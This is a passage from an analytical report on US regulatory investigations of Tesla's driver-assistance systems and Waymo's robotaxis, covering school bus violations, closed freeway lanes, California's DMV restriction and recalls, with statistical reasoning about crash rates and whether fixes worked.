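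Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The true number of crashes may be higher, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying them consistently.

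NHTSA followed up with *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July containing 24 requests. In one, it asked why Tesla had changed a warning about impaired cameras from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Reducing false alarms might be a good reason for this, since drivers learn to ignore frequent warnings, but a weaker signal also makes a real problem easier to miss.

NHTSA also questioned whether Tesla's advertising was consistent with its insistence that drivers supervise the system. Tesla says on its website that FSD does not make the car autonomous. But when a user asked whether one could text while using FSD, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Tesla had also posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". If the company encourages drivers to look away, it can hardly treat their inattention as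 unforeseeable misuse.

Tesla asked for more time to answer eight of the requests, including those about individual crashes and software changes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. The agency appears to have announced no decision since.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate preliminary evaluation of traffic violations by cars using FSD. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. Most involved cars running red lights or entering lanes for oncoming traffic. NHTSA learned of only 14 of the 58 incidents from crash reports or the media, and of the rest from complaints to the agency.

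By 3 December 2025 the number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) also cites 4 media reports and 14 crash reports. The increase does not show that FSD was getting worse, because news of an investigation prompts more drivers to complain. The latest published step found is an extension of Tesla's deadline for some answers to 13 April 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). The evaluation does not appear to have advanced to an engineering analysis.

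Several violations happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the failure might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. The fix would help the rest of the country only if it corrected how FSD reads traffic lights in general, rather than just how it handles that intersection. A clean record in Joppa would not show which of the two Tesla had corrected.

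Driver responsibility is also a weaker defence for FSD than it was for Autopilot's frontal crashes, where most hazards had been visible for several seconds. Some cars using FSD stopped correctly at a red light and then drove into the intersection, and others changed into an oncoming lane with little warning. Even an attentive driver may not react in time to such sudden manoeuvres. NHTSA accepts that the driver is legally responsible, but is investigating whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres prevent drivers from supervising it effectively.

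### Crashes per mile

Tesla also publishes crash rates per mile as evidence that driving with its systems is safer than driving without them. Unlike a list of crashes, these rates account for how far the cars were driven. But the comparison is fair only if both rates count the same kinds of crash on similar roads.

Tesla's published crash rates typically count crashes in which an airbag or another explosively triggered safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner, deployed. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes. If Teslas crashed as often as other cars, comparing their airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would make them look more than five times safer. Tesla also misses some severe crashes, because a car with a broken antenna or no mobile signal sends no data. Senator Markey's office called the result a "self-selected dataset" that may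 undercount the most serious crashes.

Automatic reporting can also make Tesla look worse than its competitors, most of which hear about crashes mainly when customers file claims. NHTSA therefore did not compare manufacturers by the number of reports alone, but it concluded that Tesla's better data did not fully explain the difference between Tesla and its competitors.

Even with perfect reporting, differences in where Autopilot is used could make it look much safer than it is. Suppose Teslas crash once per 4 million miles on freeways and once per million miles on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90 per cent of Autopilot miles are on freeways, but only 30 per cent of manual miles are, the cars will crash once per 3.1 million miles with Autopilot and once per 1.3 million without it. Autopilot would appear more than twice as safe as manual driving, even though it made no difference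 on either type of road.

In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode. These figures would distinguish miles driven with FSD from those driven manually, but would not break them down by road type, such as freeways and city streets, or by visibility. NHTSA would still not know how many miles FSD drives in conditions that impair its cameras, such as glare and fog, which it needs to know to judge the nine crashes.

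## Waymo and school buses, 2025 to 2026: violations that continued after the fix

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. The Tesla cases lack this kind of exposure figure, and Waymo's answer does not appear to be public. But every school bus in Austin carries cameras, which recorded violations both before and after the fix, so outsiders can test Waymo's claims about the fix better than they usually can.

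### From the Atlanta video to the November update

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out beside a school bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. In NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and the car kept a safe distance from the children.

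NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October. The agency had only this one incident on file, but it thought similar incidents had very likely happened before because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Cameras in Austin recorded violations from the first week of school in August, and the count reached 12 by late October. On 29 October the school district asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in fines and fix the problem. By then, Waymo's engineers had noticed an increase in such events and written a correction. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release it as a hotfix, an update outside the normal schedule. Waymo stated in its recall report to NHTSA that it validated the hotfix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

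On 5 November, the first day of the rollout, Waymo wrote to the district about the update. The district took the letter as an assurance that the update was in place. Austin ISD's reply of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lists 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week. Five occurred after Waymo's letter, including one on 14 November in which a car stopped for a crossing student and then drove on while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

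Those five violations are weaker evidence that the hotfix failed than the district assumed. The latest of the 19 happened on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. Waymo reassured the district too early, but nobody yet knew whether the update worked.

### The violations after 17 November

Waymo refused to suspend service. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025).

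The first known violation after the rollout came on 1 December. A car passed a bus that was loading students and had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, Sneed reported in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. The next day, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem, including figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to conduct a recall. The company filed recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The remedy was the hotfix that every affected car had already received by 17 November, so the recall brought no new software.

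In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that another two or three violations followed. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) describes one on 19 December, when a car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. The NTSB lists two more incidents, on 12 and 14 January, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. The district's count was 24 by mid-January, though a spokesperson later told Blad it was 23. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January.

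On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the filing, in which the agency said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have announced a conclusion since. Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

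### One hazard, several causes

Waymo designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. The company told NHTSA that this feature predated the August release and had not caused the problem before. The feature led cars to drive past loading buses once it was combined with the release's new predictions of other road users' behaviour. Because the fault came from the interaction between two parts of the software, testing either one alone could easily have missed it.

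This fault cannot account for every violation. Waymo says that it did not deploy the release widely until mid-September and that the first known event from the fault was on 22 September, but the Austin cameras had recorded violations since August. Atlanta's schools counted nine from May 2025 onwards, according to Blad. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 14 November, so at least seven either had another cause or never became citations that Waymo linked to this fault.

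The videos also suggest other causes. Reporters from KXAN, a local station whose investigation NewsNation carried, saw some cars drive past the first of a bus's two stop arms and then stop abruptly beside the bus. These cars probably recognised the bus's signals too late, which is a different fault from stopping correctly and leaving early. Koopman objects that Waymo's explanation also does not fit the many cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. Waymo later worked with the district to collect data on light patterns. Such data could help cars recognise a loading bus, but would do little for a car whose software had recognised the bus and determined that the car was blocking it.

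On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a loading school bus, then drove past it because a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. Three other cars passed the bus after the Waymo stopped, a fourth passed while the Waymo waited for the assistant's answer, and a fifth followed the Waymo past. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, but correcting the car's predictions could hardly have prevented the assistant's error.

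A safety case for a robotaxi therefore has to cover its remote assistants as well as its software. Five weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo under what criteria a remote assistant could let a car proceed despite a stopped school bus. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm the first one's answer, or make the car stay stopped whenever its sensors detect an extended stop arm. Either measure would cause some unnecessary waiting, but one mistaken answer would no longer be enough to send a car past a loading bus.

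Each cause adds to the total rate of violations, so fixing one only removes its share. Austin recorded 19 violations over roughly 12.5 school weeks. Suppose that 12 came from the prediction fault and seven from other causes. Completely fixing the prediction fault would still have left seven violations over the same period, or a little more than one every two weeks.

### Did the update reduce violations?

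The district's total rose by five violations between its November letter and mid-January. Allowing three weeks for holidays, that period had a little over five school weeks, so the rate fell from 1.5 violations a week to about 0.9. If the update had made no difference, the binomial test used for the invented fleet gives a 20 to 25 per cent chance of a result at least this good. If it had removed 12 of every 19 violations, we would expect three, with about an 18 per cent chance of five or more. The Austin record is therefore compatible with an update that did nothing or one that prevented all the violations it targeted. Waymo's claim of "material improvement" may have been true, but these counts could not confirm it.

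The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though NHTSA found that most of them came after it, because the later period was much longer. About 13 school weeks passed between the start of the 2025 school year and 17 November, and about 35 between then and the opening of the recall query. If the weekly rate had stayed the same, nearly three quarters of the incidents would have fallen in the later period, even without growth in the fleet. A bare majority would mean that the rate had dropped considerably.

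The timing of the later incidents could reverse that conclusion. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If the incidents also stopped then, the later period lasted only about 15 school weeks, and a share of 54 per cent would be enough to show no improvement before March. NHTSA has the dates but has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny. The Austin district's published figures show 19 violations before the update was complete and about five after it, so most came before. NHTSA must therefore have identified later incidents that the district had not announced by January, or have left out some of the earlier ones.

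Whether the remedy was adequate also depends on which violations NHTSA counts. Its December 2025 letter covered any car that passed a school bus with the stop arm extended, whether or not the car had slowed first, but the recall covered only cars that had stopped or were stopping and then proceeded.

### Koopman's case for a stand-down

Koopman argues that Waymo's safety case has collapsed, counting the original software, the November fix and the December recall as three failures by the company.

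Waymo's recall report shows that the November fix and the recall were the same update, so by December Waymo had made only one documented attempt to fix the problem, not two. This weakens the argument. In the earlier example, an assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence in an operator's fixes. One failed fix lowers that to 82 per cent and two lower it to 75 per cent, so confidence falls but does not collapse. The operator's claim about school buses would fail at once, but its other claims would need more checking, not automatic rejection.

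Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, from June 2026, adds flooded roads and freeway construction zones to the hazards for which Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and then had more incidents. Failures on three separate hazards are better evidence about a company's testing than repeated failures on one. But successful quick fixes rarely make the news, so the three cases don't show how often quick fixes fail. Koopman asks how many other quick fixes there have been, and Waymo could answer by publishing the full list with the results.

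His practical recommendation, that Waymo should exclude stopped school buses from the operational design domain until it has a proven fix, does not depend on the whole safety case having collapsed. Excluding buses is harder than excluding freeways, because a bus can stop on almost any street. Koopman therefore combines avoiding buses with a safe shutdown if a car meets one anyway. He suggests several ways to do this:

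- Avoid scheduled bus stops at the times when children use them.
- Use bus locations from the tracking app that Austin's schools have had since 2016.
- Treat every stopped school bus as though it were loading.
- Put safety drivers in cars that operate near school buses.

A shutdown requires the car to detect the bus, so it would not help if the car detected the bus too late. But on 12 January the car had already stopped, and a rule to treat every stopped school bus as loading would have kept it stopped.

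These measures would probably have been cheaper than the one the district demanded. The district's two periods add up to eight hours and ten minutes of every school day and include both rush hours, so Waymo would have lost much of its daytime business. That loss was a reasonable objection to the district's plan, but not to avoiding bus stops for the few minutes when children are there. As far as Koopman knew, Waymo had adopted none of the alternatives.

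Waymo's refusal was easier to defend on 20 November than after 1 December. On 20 November, the last cars had received the update only three days earlier and no known violation had happened since, so Waymo could reasonably hope that the fix had worked. It had little evidence, though, since even at the old rate there was about a 40 per cent chance of three school days without a violation. After the violation on 1 December, Waymo could no longer justify its refusal this way, because every affected car was supposed to have the update by then. It should then at least have kept its cars away from scheduled stops until it understood why the violation had happened. Instead, it announced on 5 December that it would continue full service.

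### Average safety and the lack of collisions

Waymo defended its decision partly by saying that it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure averages over situations that have nothing to do with school buses, and it comes largely from older software. According to NHTSA, Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the August release. At two million miles a week, it would have added only about 40 million more by early December.

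In January 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, made a claim that was more relevant because it was specifically about school buses. According to Blad, he said that Waymo's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and that he was confident they did so better than human drivers. To support this, Waymo would have to publish the number of encounters, the number of violations and an equivalent rate for human drivers. Its Safety Board had looked at human rates before deciding on the recall, so the company had at least some of this information.

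Waymo also points out that none of the violations led to a collision. But with only 24 violations, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 12 per cent of such violations lead to one. If violations had continued at 0.9 a week, Austin would have had about 32 in a 36-week school year. If each had a 1 per cent chance of injuring a child, the chance of at least one injury that year would have been 28 per cent. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, it would have been about 3 per cent.

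There are good reasons to favour the lower figure. Waymo told KXAN that its cars had proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path, and according to the recall report, the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working. A car that can detect children is less dangerous than a driver too distracted to notice the bus. But six of the videos KXAN reviewed showed children, and a bus can hide a child until the child steps into the road.

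On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, in a separate accident that does not appear to have involved a school bus. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. She had minor injuries. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car did better than a person would have but still could not avoid her. The law makes drivers wait for a school bus so that a child's safety does not depend on anyone's reactions.

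### Violations per car and per encounter

Waymo seems to be about ten times worse than human drivers around school buses, according to Koopman's comparison of violations per car. He based the human figure on about 7,000 violations in a city of some 700,000 people with about two cars per household.

Much of this difference may exist simply because robotaxis drive more. NHTSA's estimates of 2,000 cars and two million miles a week give 1,000 miles per car. If a private car covers about 250 miles a week, the comparison over the 21 weeks from late August to mid-January looks like this:

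| | Waymo in Austin | All cars in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 200 | About 600,000 |
| Violations | 24 | About 7,000 |
| Violations per 100 cars | 12 | 1.2 |
| Miles per car per week | 1,000 | 250 (assumed) |
| Violations per million miles | 5.7 | 2.2 |

Adjusting for mileage reduces the ratio from ten to about two and a half. If Waymo's fleet was closer to the 3,067 vehicles in the recall, each car drove fewer miles and the ratio is about four.

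Violations per mile don't account for how often a car meets a loading school bus. Private cars cover many of their miles on freeways, where no school bus stops to load children, while a robotaxi in the city may pass bus stops all morning. But robotaxis also drive at night, when school buses aren't running. If a Waymo car met two and a half to four times as many loading buses per mile as a private car, its violation rate per encounter would be no worse than average. Waymo appears to have been somewhat worse than the average Austin driver at stopping for school buses in autumn 2025, but the figures are too rough to establish this.

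They do not show that Waymo was better, and even average performance would fall short of Koopman's standard of a careful and competent driver, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or in a hurry. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same bus that the Waymo car passed, and few people would accept their behaviour as the standard for a robotaxi.

Koopman also argues that people learn from tickets better than Waymo's cars do. An Austin police official said that about 98 per cent of drivers who received a school bus violation in the first semester did not receive a second, but this is no evidence that tickets work. Only about 1 per cent of cars had any violation in that period, so if violations happened at random, fewer than 1 per cent of the cars with one violation would have had another, even if no driver had learned anything. The actual repeat rate was higher,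 at about 2 per cent.

The district's totals are also inconclusive. School Transportation News reports that violations fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year before the current camera programme to a little over 7,000. But NewsNation reports that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025, so the lower figure may cover only part of a school year.

Waymo should improve faster than human drivers because a software update can correct every car in its fleet within days, while a ticket can change the behaviour of only one driver. Waymo therefore has less excuse for repeating a mistake, even if its initial violation rate was no worse than average.

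### What cameras and citations can show

Austin's record is detailed because the district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a police official describes the citation process. Software sends possible violations to BusPatrol, the camera contractor, whose staff select those that seem to break Texas law. The district's police then decide whether to issue a citation, which they mail to the vehicle's registered owner. Human drivers and robotaxis go through the same process, so the cameras are a reasonable basis for comparing them within Austin.

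Counts from different cities are much harder to compare. Atlanta's schools reported six or nine violations, depending on the source, and the Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented incidents. A reader cannot treat the Los Angeles figure as evidence of safe driving without knowing how closely anyone was watching for violations. If Waymo's other cars had illegally passed buses as often as those in Austin, a fleet of 2,000 to 3,067 would have committed about 15 to 23 violations a week nationwide. The real number could be much lower, because the number of school buses and the rules for passing them vary by location. But the calculation shows how many violations could go unrecorded in cities without bus cameras.

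The same problem affects Waymo's statement of November 2026 that it had "received no citations since March". In Austin this would be strong evidence of improvement. There were about 20 school weeks from April to early November, so the winter's rate of 0.9 citations a week would have produced about 18. If there were none, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. This assumes that the cameras and police worked as before and that Waymo's cars still drove at the hours when children board.

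Violations elsewhere may have gone uncited. Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026) reports that penalising driverless cars can be difficult, depending on the type of violation. NHTSA can check Waymo's statement against the company's logs, including for violations that no camera recorded.

If the violations did stop in March, they stopped about four months after the update that Waymo had called sufficient. Waymo attributes the result to "significant improvements to vehicle behavior" but doesn't say what changed. NHTSA needs to know whether it was new software, different instructions for remote assistants or less driving near school buses, since a future release could undo any of these. Fleet growth could also offset the improvement. According to an October 2026 report in Claims Journal, Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars, roughly 7 to 10 times as many as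 it had in late 2025. If encounters with school buses grew in proportion, then even with a tenfold reduction in the violation rate, the total number of violations would be between two thirds of the 2025 total and all of it.

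## Waymo on closed freeway lanes, 2026: from a company pause to a state restriction

Waymo took its cars off freeways after they drove into roadworks in spring 2026. It had been less cautious with school buses, refusing to suspend service around them after its fix. The cars returned to freeways after a recall and drove into closed lanes again. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from the state's freeways.

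### The spring entries and the June recall

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars identify and respond to closures.

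On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes with active construction by driving between the cones. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. If another vehicle merges abruptly, for example, software that overweights other hazards may rate an empty lane behind a row of cones as the safest place to go. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, who recalled that the car became confused when the lanes "were kind of all merging".

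The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes. On 17 June the company filed a recall of 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, all those that could drive on freeways without a human driver. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* noted that nobody had reported an injury.

Waymo described the remedy in an amended report to NHTSA on 2 July. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures and let remote assistants do more for a car that enters one. Slowing the car and giving it more remote help limit the harm if it does enter, which was prudent because no update was certain to prevent every entry.

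Waymo started installing the software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July, perhaps because service resumed in stages.

### A quiet summer and eleven more entries

Waymo appears to have recorded no further entries until October, about 14 weeks after the return. This looked like strong evidence that the remedy had worked. The cars had made 13 known entries in roughly 27 weeks of freeway service. At that rate, we would expect six or seven in 14 weeks, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 1,000.

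But the 13 entries happened on only three days. All the cars ran similar software, so if one entered a closed lane, the next was likely to do the same. If we count days with an entry instead of cars, and assume the remedy had no effect, we would expect about 1.6 such days over the summer, with a one in five chance of none. If freeway service resumed in late July, the chance of none was about one in three.

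California let Waymo expand while the evidence for the freeway remedy was still thin. On 14 August, the California Public Utilities Commission approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The DMV had already approved both changes. The commission's approval did not concern closed lanes.

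Waymo's cars began entering closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight entries between 1 October and 6 November, citing Waymo's later recall documents. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three Waymo cars drove into a coned-off construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

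The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to overtake California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its path.

Waymo had by then tried three sets of measures against the same hazard:

| Waymo's measure | Next known entries |
|---|---|
| April: better awareness of closures and response to them | 7 on 18 May |
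| June: new software, better identification of planned closures, more remote assistance | 8 from 1 October to 6 November |
| 6 November: update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | 3 on 9 November |

The June remedy is the clearest failure, because it was meant to keep cars out of construction zones and every affected car had it by the end of that month. The April measures are a less clear case, because they followed incidents in which cars drove past closed-ramp signs, whereas the May cars drove between cones. The November update is also less clear. It had been out for only three days, and the June update had taken about two weeks to reach every car, so some of the three cars on Route 101 may not have had the November update.

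If all three count as failed fixes, the assessor from the earlier example, whose 90 per cent confidence in a new fix was based on a good record, would now be 69 per cent confident. An assessor whose initial 90 per cent was based on little more than an impression would now be less than 25 per cent confident.

It is harder to say whether the cars got worse. If the eight autumn entries before 9 November happened on separate days, cars entered closed lanes on nine days in under six weeks, compared with three days in the 27 weeks before the May pause. But the fleet was growing, and Waymo may have been watching for entries more closely. The November recall also covers closed lanes in general, so it may include events that Waymo would not have counted in spring. The software may also have had a new fault. To tell these explanations apart, Waymo would need to know how many closures its cars met in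 each period and how many they handled correctly. The June recall reports give neither number.

### Why the DMV called it an imminent hazard

The DMV's order took effect on 11 November. It restricted both of Waymo's permits for driverless cars, for commercial service and for testing, and barred the company from operating driverless cars on any freeway in California. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said Waymo's freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where workers and equipment are present.

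In the DMV's reasoning, the hazard was a driverless car moving at speed among people working on foot, and a collision could follow from it. The hazard was therefore "imminent" even though no car had hit anyone or anything in the autumn entries. The cars kept creating it in ordinary service and, as Groveman pointed out, the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". If there had been only one entry and no earlier fix, Waymo could have asked for time to find the cause. By November it had already had that time, and its remedy had not kept the cars out of closed lanes.

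The autumn figures support this reading. If the fleet had an entry on nine days out of 40, the chance of another within a week was about 80 per cent. That chance would be lower if several of the eight earlier entries happened on the same day, and lower still for California alone if some happened in other states.

As with the school bus violations, the lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety. With no collisions in eleven entries, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 24 per cent of entries cause one. If Waymo needed three months to develop a better fix, its cars would enter closed lanes about 25 times in that period at the autumn rate. If 1 per cent of entries caused a collision, the chance of at least one would be 22 per cent. A collision at freeway speed could easily kill a road worker.

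The DMV did not publish a comparison with human drivers, who also drive into roadworks. Waymo could use one to argue that its risk was acceptable, and it has the data needed for its half of the comparison: its mileage and the number of times its cars entered roadworks. But a company whose remedy has just failed should have to make that argument before it continues operating.

The incident on Interstate 280 fits the DMV's stated reason less well, because it involved police vehicles and no construction zone, but Groveman said it contributed to the order. The incident suggests a wider weakness in how the cars respond when people temporarily change the rules of a road, and helps explain why the DMV's conditions for a return cover more than construction zones.

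### California's 2026 regulations

The DMV could limit its order to freeways because California's regulations, approved on 28 April 2026, allow it to restrict where and when a company's cars operate, or how many do, without suspending the company's permit. In 2023, the DMV relied on Cruise's agreement to halve its fleet, and later suspended Cruise's permits.

The regulations also address the problem that a driverless car has no driver to ticket. When such a car breaks a traffic law, police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* lists two further requirements, which would have helped San Francisco's firefighters in 2023:

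- Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds.
- Emergency officials can electronically mark an area as closed, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

A company whose cars enter a closed area may face a restriction or suspension "depending on the circumstances of the incident", according to Sierra Daily News.

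Police notices give regulators a count of violations independent of the company, but like the school bus citations, they cover only places where someone is watching. The electronic closures would have done little on Interstate 280, where the obstruction was moving along the freeway. They might help at planned roadworks if officials are allowed to use them there, though the rules describe them as a response to a public safety issue.

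A restriction to surface streets matches the evidence well. The entries disprove a claim about freeway closures, but they don't show that the cars handle city junctions badly. Suspending the whole permit would have stopped all of Waymo's driverless service in California for a problem on one type of road. A car that misreads cones on a freeway may also misread them on city streets, but at lower speeds it has more time to stop and does less damage if it doesn't.

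The DMV could also have chosen a narrower restriction, such as keeping the cars away from known roadworks, which would have disrupted passengers less. But that would have worked only if Waymo knew where the closures were, and it had already tried to improve that knowledge in April and June. The update of 6 November was also meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. After three more entries on 9 November, the DMV had good reason to exclude freeways altogether, because a car can detect that it is on a freeway much more reliably than it can detect that a lane is closed.

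### What Waymo has to show before returning

Waymo itself decided when to return to freeways in June, but in California the DMV now makes that decision. The company must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, MyNewsLA reports. If the DMV finds that deficiencies remain, the restriction stays in force.

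The DMV has said which abilities Waymo must demonstrate, but not how well. Its statement does not set a maximum rate of entries, a number of closures the cars must pass or a type of test. Outsiders cannot check whether the evidence is good enough, and Waymo could reasonably complain that it doesn't know what would count as success. A flexible standard lets the DMV respond to whatever causes Waymo finds, but the DMV could keep that flexibility and still publish the evidence it accepts when it lifts the restriction.

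If the DMV wanted to see a tenfold reduction from entries on nine days out of 40, Waymo would need about 19 weeks of freeway service at the autumn level without an entry to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Repeating the 14 weeks without an entry after June would not be enough. Even 19 weeks would be an unreliable test if there were few roadworks in that time. A requirement based on the number of closures the cars meet would be fairer to both Waymo and the DMV.

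Waymo could collect this evidence without sending driverless cars among road workers. The order covers its two driverless permits, so Waymo still appears free to test on freeways with a safety driver. If the car were about to enter a closed lane, the driver would steer away and Waymo would record the event. Engineers could also replay the 24 known entries in simulation to check whether new software handles those closures correctly, though this would not show whether it handles closures the cars have never encountered.

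### The nationwide pause and the November recalls

By 17 November Waymo had also stopped freeway service in its other markets. Its cars had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV has no authority outside California, but the cars in Phoenix, Miami and Austin used the same technology, so the evidence against it applied there too. Service on surface streets continued, with over half a million trips a week.

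On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic, because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo had solved the hand-signal problem before filing that recall but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes. Waymo's cars are staying off freeways until it has one.

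The closed-lane recall is formally new and has its own number, so someone who only counts recalls would not see that the June remedy had failed and that the autumn entries were recurrences of the same hazard.

The inclusion of sixth-generation systems also corrects a suggestion InsideEVs made in June, that the new Ojai vans should be unaffected because the recall covered only the fifth generation. Waymo had excluded other systems because they could not yet drive on freeways without a human driver, and it had not claimed that they would recognise a closed lane.

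### Different recalls as one pattern

Waymo had also filed a recall over flooded roads in May 2026, covering 3,791 vehicles according to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026). Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads, a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop. By 20 April, as an interim remedy, Waymo had updated the cars' maps and tightened its weather limits so that service would pause more readily. NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still in development.

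Including the school bus recall of December 2025, Waymo filed five recalls in less than a year. The count alone is weak evidence of how safe the cars are. Waymo's fleet grew by nearly half between the first and last of these recalls, and the company had recently started driving on freeways, where its cars faced new hazards. A company that files recalls readily will also look worse than one that fixes faults without filing recalls.

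The faults were alike in that each time a car went ahead where something temporary should have held it back: a bus's stop arm, water, cones or an officer's hand. In two of the recalls, Waymo also described similar causes. At school buses the software prioritized clearing the way over staying still, and at roadworks it prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of a closed lane. Waymo corrected these priorities separately. If the software generally gives temporary restrictions too little weight, correcting it one hazard at a time will leave similar faults that emerge on the road.

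This is only a hypothesis, and it is weaker because the class was defined after the incidents. "Went ahead when it should have waited" describes a large share of all driving errors. In the freeway and flood cases, the cars may also have failed because they could not judge what they were seeing, which is a different problem from misplaced priorities. Waymo could test the hypothesis by trying its cars on temporary restrictions that have not yet caused a recall, such as a worker with a handheld stop sign or a street closed for a market. If the cars handle these well, the recalls probably have separate causes.

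Weather limits keep cars out of floods only if Waymo recognises the danger in time, and closure data keep them out of freeway roadworks only if the data are complete. An operator that excludes a condition from the operational design domain therefore also needs evidence that it can tell when that condition is present.

### Waymo's defence of its process

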